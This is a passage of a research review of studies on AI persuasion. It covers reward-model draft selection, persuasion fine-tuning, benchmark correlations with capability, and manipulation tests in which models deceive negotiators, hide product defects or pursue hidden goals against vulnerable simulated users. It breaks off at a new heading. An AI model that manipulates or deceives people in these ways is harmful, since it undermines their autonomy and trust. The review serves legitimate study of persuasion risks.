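OpenAI's post-training is secret, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their own methods, explicitly aimed at persuasion. The more successful one used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier conversations and the changes of opinion that followed. It learned to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 drafts in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With 12 drafts per turn, a typical seven-turn conversation required 84 drafts.

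Using a reward model added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to an average effect of 7.3 pp on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations added only 0.26 pp, and combining the two methods produced no detectable extra gain. Fine-tuning may have added little because a conversation can change someone's opinion a lot when that person is easy to persuade, and a model that copies such a conversation learns little about persuading anyone else. The reward model had the advantage of learning from failures as well as successes.

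The single-message study had already given some reason to expect that selection would work. After accounting for model size, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasiveness had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.98 pp between models and 3.42 pp between individual messages. Which message a reader got therefore mattered more than which model wrote it. If messages vary by that much and follow a bell curve, always picking the best of twelve would gain about 5.6 pp on average. A reward model can't pick that well, and drafts of the same reply probably differ less than whole messages do.

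In the preprint of the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that using the reward model increased the persuasive effect of the small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 percentage points. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small, widely-available models" can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones.

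Fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations hardly helped. It matched GPT-4o because a version of GPT-4o judged every draft and selected the replies. The small model could write persuasive replies some of the time, but it took a far more competent model to identify them. A small reward model might do nearly as well, which would make the laptop-sized persuader that worries the researchers a real possibility. Until someone shows that, the experiment is weak evidence that persuasive skill can exist without much general competence.

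The reward model helped commercial models much less. It made no measurable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third, for an average gain of 0.63 pp on top of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. They also regard their results as a lower bound, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A system that could switch between strategies would have more varied replies to choose from.

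### Training the model itself

Two other studies both made the model more persuasive by changing its parameters, but each has a weakness that makes its result hard to interpret.

Dalmiere and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. Another developer had already altered the model so that it refused fewer requests, but it still answered some requests for persuasive text with "I can't help with this kind of request". The first stage used text from conspiracy websites, which made the model compliant. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned it on claims and arguments from Anthropic's 2024 data. The third was *preference optimization*, in which the model sees two arguments for the same claim and learns to favour the one that moved readers more. For a winning argument $w$ and a losing argument $l$, this stage tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

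$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives to an argument, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\tau$ is a setting the researchers choose. The expression is zero when training has shifted the model towards the winner, relative to the loser, by $1/(2\tau)$. This fixed target keeps training from pushing the two probabilities apart without limit.

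The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether Washington, DC and Puerto Rico should become states. Each person read either a neutral text or texts that one of four models had tailored to their profile. On the study's own scale, attitudes moved by an average of 0.103 after texts from the conspiracy-trained model and 0.178 after texts from the model that also had persuasive fine-tuning. The difference is about 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small to moderate effect. Adding preference optimization raised the average only to 0.185, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The researchers note that this doesn't prove preference optimization is useless. It used the same data as the fine-tuning, from which the model may already have learned most of what it could.

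Fine-tuning worked here but failed in the *Science* study. The two studies started from very different models. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one trained on conspiracy websites, and they didn't test Llama without that training. Fine-tuning on clear arguments may simply have taught the model to write a proper argument again. In that case, the gain would be another instance of task completion, and it would be weak evidence on whether fine-tuning can make a competent model more persuasive.

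Oddly, GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text in this study (0.055 against 0.056), even though it was told to persuade and given information about each reader. In the 2024 single-message study, GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't register their study in advance, and the training effects depended on what people thought beforehand, which violated an assumption of their planned analysis. It would be unwise to rely much on the result until someone repeats it.

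Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to persuade. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The listener was another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which rated its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuader's reward was the listener's rating after the message minus the rating expected without persuasion. Because the listener was simulated, the persuader could practise on about 2,700 cases without the expense of paying human participants.

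Training raised the small model's average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 points to 0.38. That nearly matched the larger models from the same family, which gained 0.42 (8 billion parameters) and 0.44 (70 billion) without such training. The small model remained far behind GPT-4o at 0.62 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 1.27.

After training, the persuader also did better with listeners it had not trained with. One of the two training methods raised its gain from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral 7B as the listener, and from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B. This suggests it learned more than how to exploit one listener's quirks. But the choice of listener made far more difference than training did. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama, which mainly shows that Mistral is easy to persuade. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and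 the reviewers generally found Llama's changes of opinion reasonable. Nobody tested whether the trained model persuaded people any better.

### Whether the same training could lower persuasiveness

None of these studies trained a model to persuade less, and how the gains arose is another reason to doubt that training could reverse them.

The reward model only made the chatbot's best responses more frequent. A developer could reverse this filter, but anyone who ran the model without it would get the full ability back. Reinforcement learning might also just make existing behavior more frequent. Cheng and You found that their trained model gave more information and expressed its confidence more carefully, but it may have been able to do both before training. If persuasion training works this way, reversing it would mostly change how a model usually behaves. That is closer to the view that developers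 can influence only a model's willingness to persuade than to the view that they can remove the skill.

Even a filter that sends the least persuasive draft might do little to reduce the persuasiveness of the leading commercial models. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that such models produce drafts of similar persuasiveness, sending the least persuasive of twelve would lower the effect about as little as sending the most persuasive raised it.

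A developer could reduce a model's persuasion score to zero by damaging the model, because a model that can't keep to the subject persuades nobody. A lower score is therefore harder to interpret than a higher one, which at least means that the model can do something it didn't do before. Quizzing people on the model's explanations would expose the damage, but none of these studies did so.

The strongest evidence that persuasiveness can be separated from general competence is probably the older GPT-4o. Its persuasive effect was about a quarter below that of its successor, which had the same estimated compute, yet it was a capable general assistant that millions of people used. This suggests that a less persuasive model can still be useful. But its effect of 8.6 percentage points is still large for a short conversation, so it is far from an example of a capable model that persuades weakly. Because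 the older version came first, it also can't show that a developer could remove the newer version's extra persuasiveness and keep its other improvements.

Researchers could test part of this without training anything. They could have a model write many explanations of the same pension bill, measure how much each one changes readers' opinions, and quiz other readers on what they learned. If some explanations teach just as much but persuade much less, developers could train a model to write like those. If the explanations that teach the most are always the most persuasive, reversing the reward model would also make the explanations less informative.

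## Whether persuasion tests measure more than general capability

If persuasion is only general competence plus a goal, models should rank in much the same order on persuasiveness as on general capability. In experiments on people, larger models have tended to be more persuasive, but most of these experiments tested only one kind of task, arguing for a political position. Automated tests need no human participants, so they are cheap enough for researchers to try many kinds of persuasive task on the same models.

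The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's *rank correlation*, written $\rho$. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capability and 3rd, 1st, 5th, 2nd and 4th on persuasion. The squared differences are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so $\rho$ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. If the only changes were that the top two swapped places and so did the bottom two, $\rho$ would be 0.8.

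In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI safety tests measure anything besides capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the scores on a common scale, and calculated the weighted sum that varied most across the models (the first principal component). This sum captured about 71 per cent of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety test.

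For comparison, they note that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. They call anything below 0.4 low. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79, so a developer could get a higher "safety" score by building a more capable model. A persuasion test with a correlation that high would likewise reveal little about persuasion.

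### Nine tests on fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues applied this check to persuasion. They tested fifteen models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to two leading 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They adapted nine published tests so that GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o acted as judge. Five of the tests involve rational persuasion, such as convincing someone to eat less meat, and the other four involve manipulation, such as posing as a con artist to get money.

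The tests' rankings of the models agreed only weakly. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Because there were only fifteen models, the average is imprecise, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50.

Weak agreement could also come from noisy tests. Researchers can estimate a test's *reliability* by splitting its items into two halves and checking how closely the results from the halves match, where 1 is a perfect match. If tests $a$ and $b$ have reliabilities $r_a$ and $r_b$, the correlation they would show without noise is roughly

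$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}.$$

For example, if two tests correlate at 0.25 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.25/0.8 = 0.31. Eight of the nine tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, and the correction raised their average correlation only to 0.29, below the 0.7 commonly used as the threshold for saying that two tests measure the same thing. The ninth test, in which a model argues for a wrong answer in a three-way debate, had a reliability of only 0.74, so the researchers left it out of the main average and most later analyses.

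The limited agreement between tests came mostly from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five they reached through developers' services, which included the most capable ones. Small models do badly on most of these tests, perhaps because they struggle to stay on the issue and argue for the assigned side, as the weakest models did in Hackenburg and colleagues' single-message study. Among models that can do the tasks, the ranking depends heavily on which task is used.

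A model's ranking may also depend on who it is trying to persuade. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model as the simulated listener in two of the tests, the rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But the meat test uses two simulated people, one easy and one hard to persuade, and the rankings from the two correlated at −0.30. In another test, the simulated listener accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist. People don't behave like that, and a model that is good at persuading GPT-4.1 mini isn't necessarily good at persuading a voter.

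### Removing capability from the scores

To measure capability, Dementaviciute and colleagues averaged each model's standardized scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. The following table shows how closely each of the eight reliable tests' rankings of the models matched the ranking by capability.

| Test | The model's task | Kind | Correlation with capability |
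|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
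| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |

Scores on four of the five rational persuasion tests positively correlate with general capability more strongly than chance would explain, and the correlation for the fifth, Benign Request, is just short of that threshold. Of the three manipulation tests, only MakeMeSay shows such a correlation. More capable models tended to do worse on False Claim.

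The Subjective Opinion result fits the view that persuasive ability is inseparable from general competence, because the test's ranking of models is closer to the capability ranking than to that of any other persuasion test. In the other rational tests, factors other than capability could play a larger part. A correlation of 0.6 means that capability accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in the models' ranks, and the tests are too reliable for noise to explain most of the rest. The sample also favours a high correlation because its models differ enormously in capability.

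Some of the remaining 64 per cent may be general competence rather than persuasive skill. MMLU-Pro and IFEval don't measure how well a model writes or follows another person's train of thought, and an explainer needs both abilities. Some of the remainder may also reflect a style that GPT-4o happens to favour.

If there were a persuasive skill separate from capability, the tests should still agree after the researchers removed capability from the rankings. They did this with a *partial correlation*. If tests $a$ and $b$ correlate with capability $C$ at $\rho_{aC}$ and $\rho_{bC}$, the correlation that remains is

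$$\rho_{ab\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{ab} - \rho_{aC}\,\rho_{bC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{aC}^2)(1-\rho_{bC}^2)}}.$$

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, for example, correlate at 0.56. Their correlations with capability are 0.90 and 0.63, so capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57, and controlling for it leaves essentially no correlation between them. For other pairs, controlling for capability increases the agreement. False Claim and Reduce Meat correlate at −0.11, but capability alone would produce a correlation of −0.36, because it correlates negatively with False Claim and positively with Reduce Meat. Their partial correlation is therefore 0.39.

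Across all eight tests, the average fell from 0.25 to 0.15, which leaves little sign of a single persuasive skill that all the tests measure. Persuasion could still be separable from general competence if it consists of several skills, but a developer would then have to weaken each of them. A low score on one test would give little assurance about the others.

### Seeming persuasive and winning the argument

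Reasoning is part of general competence. If models seemed persuasive because they reason well, the most persuasive debaters should also be the ones who win arguments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasiveness with winning arguments in 192 written debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium). Each model debated in three set-ups: alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

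For the first ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of short debate excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The second came from a formal system of rules for debate, in which each sentence counts as a move, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, conceding or retracting. For example, if one side claims that the state should spend more on hospitals, the other can ask why and then challenge the reasons. Software records what each side has committed itself to. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and a debate that runs too long is a draw.

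Readers found the nine model set-ups the most persuasive debaters. Under the formal rules, a student came first, and students held five of the top ten places (the paper's text says six, but its table lists five). The two rankings disagreed on the order of 38 per cent of all pairs of debaters, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. GPT-4o with the team and the database ranked first for persuasiveness but thirteenth under the formal rules. The student whom readers found least persuasive came tenth under those rules.

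Comparing set-ups of the same model is especially useful because the model itself stays the same. All three models ranked higher for seeming persuasive with the database than without it, but lower under the formal rules. This suggests that something other than a model's own competence can make it seem more persuasive, and that impressing readers is partly independent of winning the argument.

The formal result is less objective than it sounds, though, because each model decides for itself whether it has conceded. A model that never concedes can't lose, and one trained to be agreeable may concede an argument it could have won. The students might simply have been less willing to concede. Robinson and colleagues also report no significance tests, and the plain version of Mistral Medium, which ranked second under the formal rules, never debated a human. The readers judged who argued more persuasively,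 but nobody measured whether the debates changed the readers' own minds.

### A distinct ability, or unwillingness to manipulate

The manipulation tests are the best candidates for measuring a skill separate from general competence, since scores on two of the three reliable ones don't rise with capability. Perhaps deceiving someone requires a skill that models don't acquire by getting better at mathematics and following instructions. Or perhaps the more capable models are able to manipulate but refuse, and the tests count refusal as failure.

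Counting refusals as failures lowers the measured correlation between persuasion tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every attempt at MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refused attempts as zero. When they excluded refused or empty attempts instead, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

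Excluding these attempts misses less obvious refusals. In the False Claim test, the model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When both kinds of refusal are counted, refusal rates ranged from 12 to 84 per cent across models. More capable models refused more often, and models that refused more often scored lower ($\rho$ = −0.81).

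When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the ranking followed capability, and its average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent across models. The earlier ranking had depended mostly on models' willingness to argue for the false claim, although it had looked like the clearest case of manipulation as a separate ability.

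A model that argues for only a third of the false claims may be arguing for the most believable ones, which would inflate its success rate in this comparison. Comparing models only on the questions where all of them supported the false answer would reduce the problem, but few questions might be left when models decline this often.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement between manipulation tests. They put six models in situations where deceiving others could benefit them, such as overstating how much they valued something in a negotiation, hiding a product's defects from a buyer, or arguing for a false claim in front of three AI jurors. Across five of these situations, the average rank correlation was 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative when selling. With six models, a single correlation near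 zero has a standard error of about 0.45, so the result for any one pair of tests means little. The study also lists GPT-5's identifier for the model it calls GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V3.2's identifier for the one it calls DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Most of these tests measure how much a model manipulates, not how well. In the negotiation, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its valuation about 12 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 10 per cent. But when Zaman and colleagues made the penalty for lying so high that lying was always a losing choice, Claude and the four other models that reason before answering almost stopped lying, while Llama continued as before. The researchers suspect that Llama wasn't weighing the penalty at all. Two models can therefore have similar manipulation scores for different reasons. The debate test does measure success, by how far the jurors' beliefs shifted,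 but the result depended mainly on what the jurors had believed beforehand.

More capable models don't always manipulate less. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user on matters such as shopping, careers and relationships. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o then scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies, including flattery, false urgency and encouraging dependence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 scored clearly higher than the rest. All four also had high scores on Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest Arena score of the twelve models with one but was not among the four. Yue and colleagues suggest that its post-training may have separated capability from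 manipulation.

GPT-5.4 is an encouraging sign that a capable model can manipulate less, but the result shows only that it used fewer of these strategies, not that it would be bad at them. Arena scores are also an awkward measure of capability here, because they depend on how much people like a model's answers, and being liked helps a persuader.

The scoring has problems too. The researchers told GPT-4o, which did the scoring, that even one extra sentence of sympathy could count as manipulation, and its scores correlated only moderately with human annotators' scores (0.46). They also told the simulated user to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness, so the test is a poor guide to whether the strategies would work on people.

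The CogManip and False Claim results may differ because the request for manipulation is more explicit in False Claim. Models in that test are asked to produce misleading evidence, and capable ones often recognize such a request and decline. CogManip gives the model a goal and a vulnerable user but no instruction to deceive, so there is less to refuse. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies tested different models and measured different things.

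Willingness is the better-supported explanation for now. Rescoring False Claim changed its result as that explanation predicts, and in MakeMeSay, where only one model refused throughout, success did rise with capability. The low average correlation between manipulation tests, 0.03, is also evidence against the other explanation, because the tests should agree if manipulation is a single distinct ability. But willingness can't be the whole explanation, since most of the disagreement between tests remains after refusals are excluded. Different kinds of manipulation may need different skills.

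Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can separate the two by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Outside researchers usually have only the released version. The released version of Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first or second in all but one of the rational persuasion tests, but last or second to last in every reliable test of manipulation. Someone who saw only the manipulation scores could easily mistake it for a capable model that is bad at persuasion.

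## What makes models persuasive in conversation

How far a developer could weaken a model's ability to persuade without harming its ability to explain depends partly on how the model persuades. The harm would probably be greater if it persuades mainly with facts, which explanations also need, than if it relies on stories and warmth, which they can do without.

Models were more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking with a model. Messages written by GPT-4o moved participants by 6.1 pp, and those written by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 pp. Conversations with the same models moved people by a further 2.9 and 3.6 pp, respectively. A conversation has room for more facts and lets the model answer objections, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

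### Eight ways to persuade

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The table shows how persuasive the models were with each prompt compared with the basic prompt, averaged over all three experiments. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

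| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Effect compared with basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 pp | 21.8 |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetoric found in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 pp | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 pp | 12.0 |
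| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 pp | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 pp | 2.4 |

The models shifted people's views by 10.60 percentage points with the information prompt, 27 per cent more than the 8.34 points with the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. This is a little surprising for deep canvassing, which has worked for human canvassers on doorsteps. According to a check with GPT-4o, the models mostly followed their instructions, but they may have done so badly. Asking someone about their views also uses up much of a nine-minute conversation.

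Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 across prompts. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be weak or almost perfect. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts because they assigned them at random, but a prompt changes more than the number of claims. The information prompt, for example, asked for high-quality evidence as well as a lot of it.

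They also estimated how much of the variation in persuasiveness the number of claims could explain. For each experimental condition, they predicted the average number of claims from the model, prompt, training method and use of personalization. They used that number to predict people's final opinions, and compared the result with a baseline that left out claims and with a fuller statistical model that used everything known about the condition:

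$$\text{share explained} = \frac{R^2_{\text{claims}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $R^2$ is the proportion of the variation in opinions that each version accounts for. Suppose the baseline accounts for 60 per cent, mostly because people who start out in favour tend to end up in favour, and the fuller version accounts for 61 per cent. If adding the number of claims to the baseline raises its figure to 60.44 per cent, the share is 0.44 of the 1 percentage point difference, or 44 per cent. The real estimate was also 44 per cent, rising to 75 per cent among models that companies had post-trained themselves. These figures concern differences between conditions, so they don't explain why one person changed their mind and another in the same condition did not.

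Several results in the same data don't fit a simple count of claims. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 pp less persuasive. A poll result is a checkable fact, but it may not give anyone a reason to agree. Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation with the information prompt and moved people by 11.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5 pp. (Grok-3's claims were also less accurate.)

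The reward model is an even clearer exception. On the open models, it added 2.32 pp of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp. The rest presumably came from choosing better facts, answering objections better, or something else that a count of claims doesn't measure.

The number of claims seems to explain only part of the difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o, which had the same estimated compute but different post-training. Without the information prompt, the newer version made 9.4 claims per conversation and the older one 2.9. At the same rate, that difference accounts for 1.9 of the 3.3 pp between them. But the information prompt raised the older version to 10.9 claims, more than the newer one made without it, and the older version was still less persuasive (10.4 pp against 11.8).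 OpenAI's changes to post-training seem to have made GPT-4o more likely to cite facts and better at using them.

### Models against human persuaders

Models can write out facts faster than people can, so comparing the two is another way to examine the role of information. In their 2026 study, run with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues had models and people argue for the same UK policies in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people recruited online, 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The researchers didn't tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking with a person or a model.

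The models were more persuasive than every human group. They led the debaters by 6.0 pp, although the debaters had chosen their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. Coaching reduced that lead to 4.1 pp. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 pp compared with the control group, and the models moved them by 5.9 pp more. The lead over ordinary people and tournament winners appears in pooled results for all the human groups, from participants whom the researchers later surveyed again. Among those participants, the models' immediate effect was 12.9 pp and the humans' was 7.3 pp.

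Style doesn't seem to explain the models' lead over human persuaders. The models used fewer emphatic words, though they also hedged less, and adjusting for both left the lead as large as before. In 71 per cent of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points.

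### Slowing the model down

To test whether the models' advantage came from writing so much so quickly, the researchers made them write at roughly human length and speed. They set targets of 51 words per message and a 92-second delay before each reply, based on the debaters' earlier conversations. Software could easily hold back each message for a randomly varied time, but length was harder to control because models follow word limits only loosely.

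The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day to correct for earlier misses. If $\bar{E}$ is the target average, $p_t$ the share of the planned conversations already collected by day $t$, and $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average length so far, the new request is

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of its conversations. To finish with an overall average of 51, it has to average (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words over the rest, so the researchers ask for that length.

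The restricted models averaged 55 words per message, compared with 294 for the unrestricted models, and made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. If the number of messages stayed about the same, the restricted models made roughly 70 per cent more claims per word. Their persuasive effect was 4.2 percentage points lower than that of the unrestricted models. The coached debaters' effect was 4.1 points lower, so the restricted models and the debaters were about equally persuasive.

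This is good evidence that models are more persuasive than skilled people because they can write more in a given time. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves are responsible, because the restriction changed both length and speed. A model that takes a minute and a half to reply may also seem more human, which could affect how people respond to it.

The restricted models were still persuasive. Across these two experiments, the unrestricted models moved people by an average of 13.9 pp. The restricted models moved people by 4.2 pp less, or nearly 10 pp, which is more than two thirds of the unrestricted effect with a third as many claims. The volume of text explains why the models beat debaters, but it doesn't explain most of their persuasiveness.

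### What a fit of 0.89 means

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared persuasive effects with claim counts across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with models. In a linear fit, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation between the 13 averages ($R^2$ = 0.89). The fit was just as close among the human conditions alone (0.89) and the model conditions alone (0.90). After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and models. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

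The line uses a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. This matches the result of the slowdown. At a constant 0.30 pp per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 pp, but the drop was only 4.2 pp. Later claims in a long conversation seem to add less than early ones, although the two studies used different models and so aren't strictly comparable.

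This close fit is limited evidence that making more claims persuades people. Each of the 13 points is an average over hundreds of conversations, which removes nearly all the variation between listeners. The number of claims would predict much less accurately whether a particular person changes their mind. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random. A debater who knows a subject well can cite more facts about it and is also likely to argue better, so better arguments may explain some of the persuasion. All the models in these conditions had the information prompt, so the fit can't show how persuasive they would have been by other means.

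Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations of how making many claims affects the listener, but they can't tell them apart with their data. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them.

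If each claim about the higher pension age gives the 58-year-old bricklayer another reason to change his mind, he is persuaded by what he learns, and a good explanation containing the same facts would have a similar effect. If he is just impressed by the length of the list, a model could leave out most of it and he would understand the bill as well as before, perhaps better.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

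Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which models tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second experiment, the share who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher than in a control group that had talked about something unrelated.

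The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with changes of opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

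Dense information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, leading them through small commitments by 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7. An explanation of how the voting system works would not need planning or commitments.

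The experiments could have missed a fairly strong relationship despite these near-zero correlations, which are based on only 15 and 8 conditions. A rough calculation puts the 95 per cent intervals at about −0.5 to 0.6 and −0.6 to 0.8. The weakest of the eight strategies also achieved about four fifths of the average effect, which suggests that most of what gets people to sign is common to all of them. Training a model to stop asking for commitments might therefore have little effect on how many people sign.

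Effects on opinions and actions might also differ because they occur mainly in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Someone who already wants electoral reform, for example, may need only a reminder and a link to sign a petition for it.

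In the donation experiment in the 2026 study of human persuaders, however, a fact-based approach did lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, raised average donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did (21.3 pence against 6.6). The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and donors also gave more.

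The facts may have worked here because they were about what a donation does. Explaining how a pound affects a child's life gives the listener a reason to donate it, while a general case against child poverty leaves them to work out what to do. But Claude used only this strategy, so the experiment can't show whether facts worked better than an emotional appeal would have. Participants' ratings suggest that facts weren't the only influence. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of motivating a donation that the researchers asked about, with the largest difference in helping them plan how to act. The result also may not carry over to larger gifts, since at most a pound was at stake.

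Practical help also featured in a study described in *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview published by the University of British Columbia. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It made more arguments, but the researcher also credits its concrete suggestions, such as which vegan brands to buy or which universities to consider. A model that couldn't make such suggestions would be less persuasive and a worse adviser.

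### People argue back less

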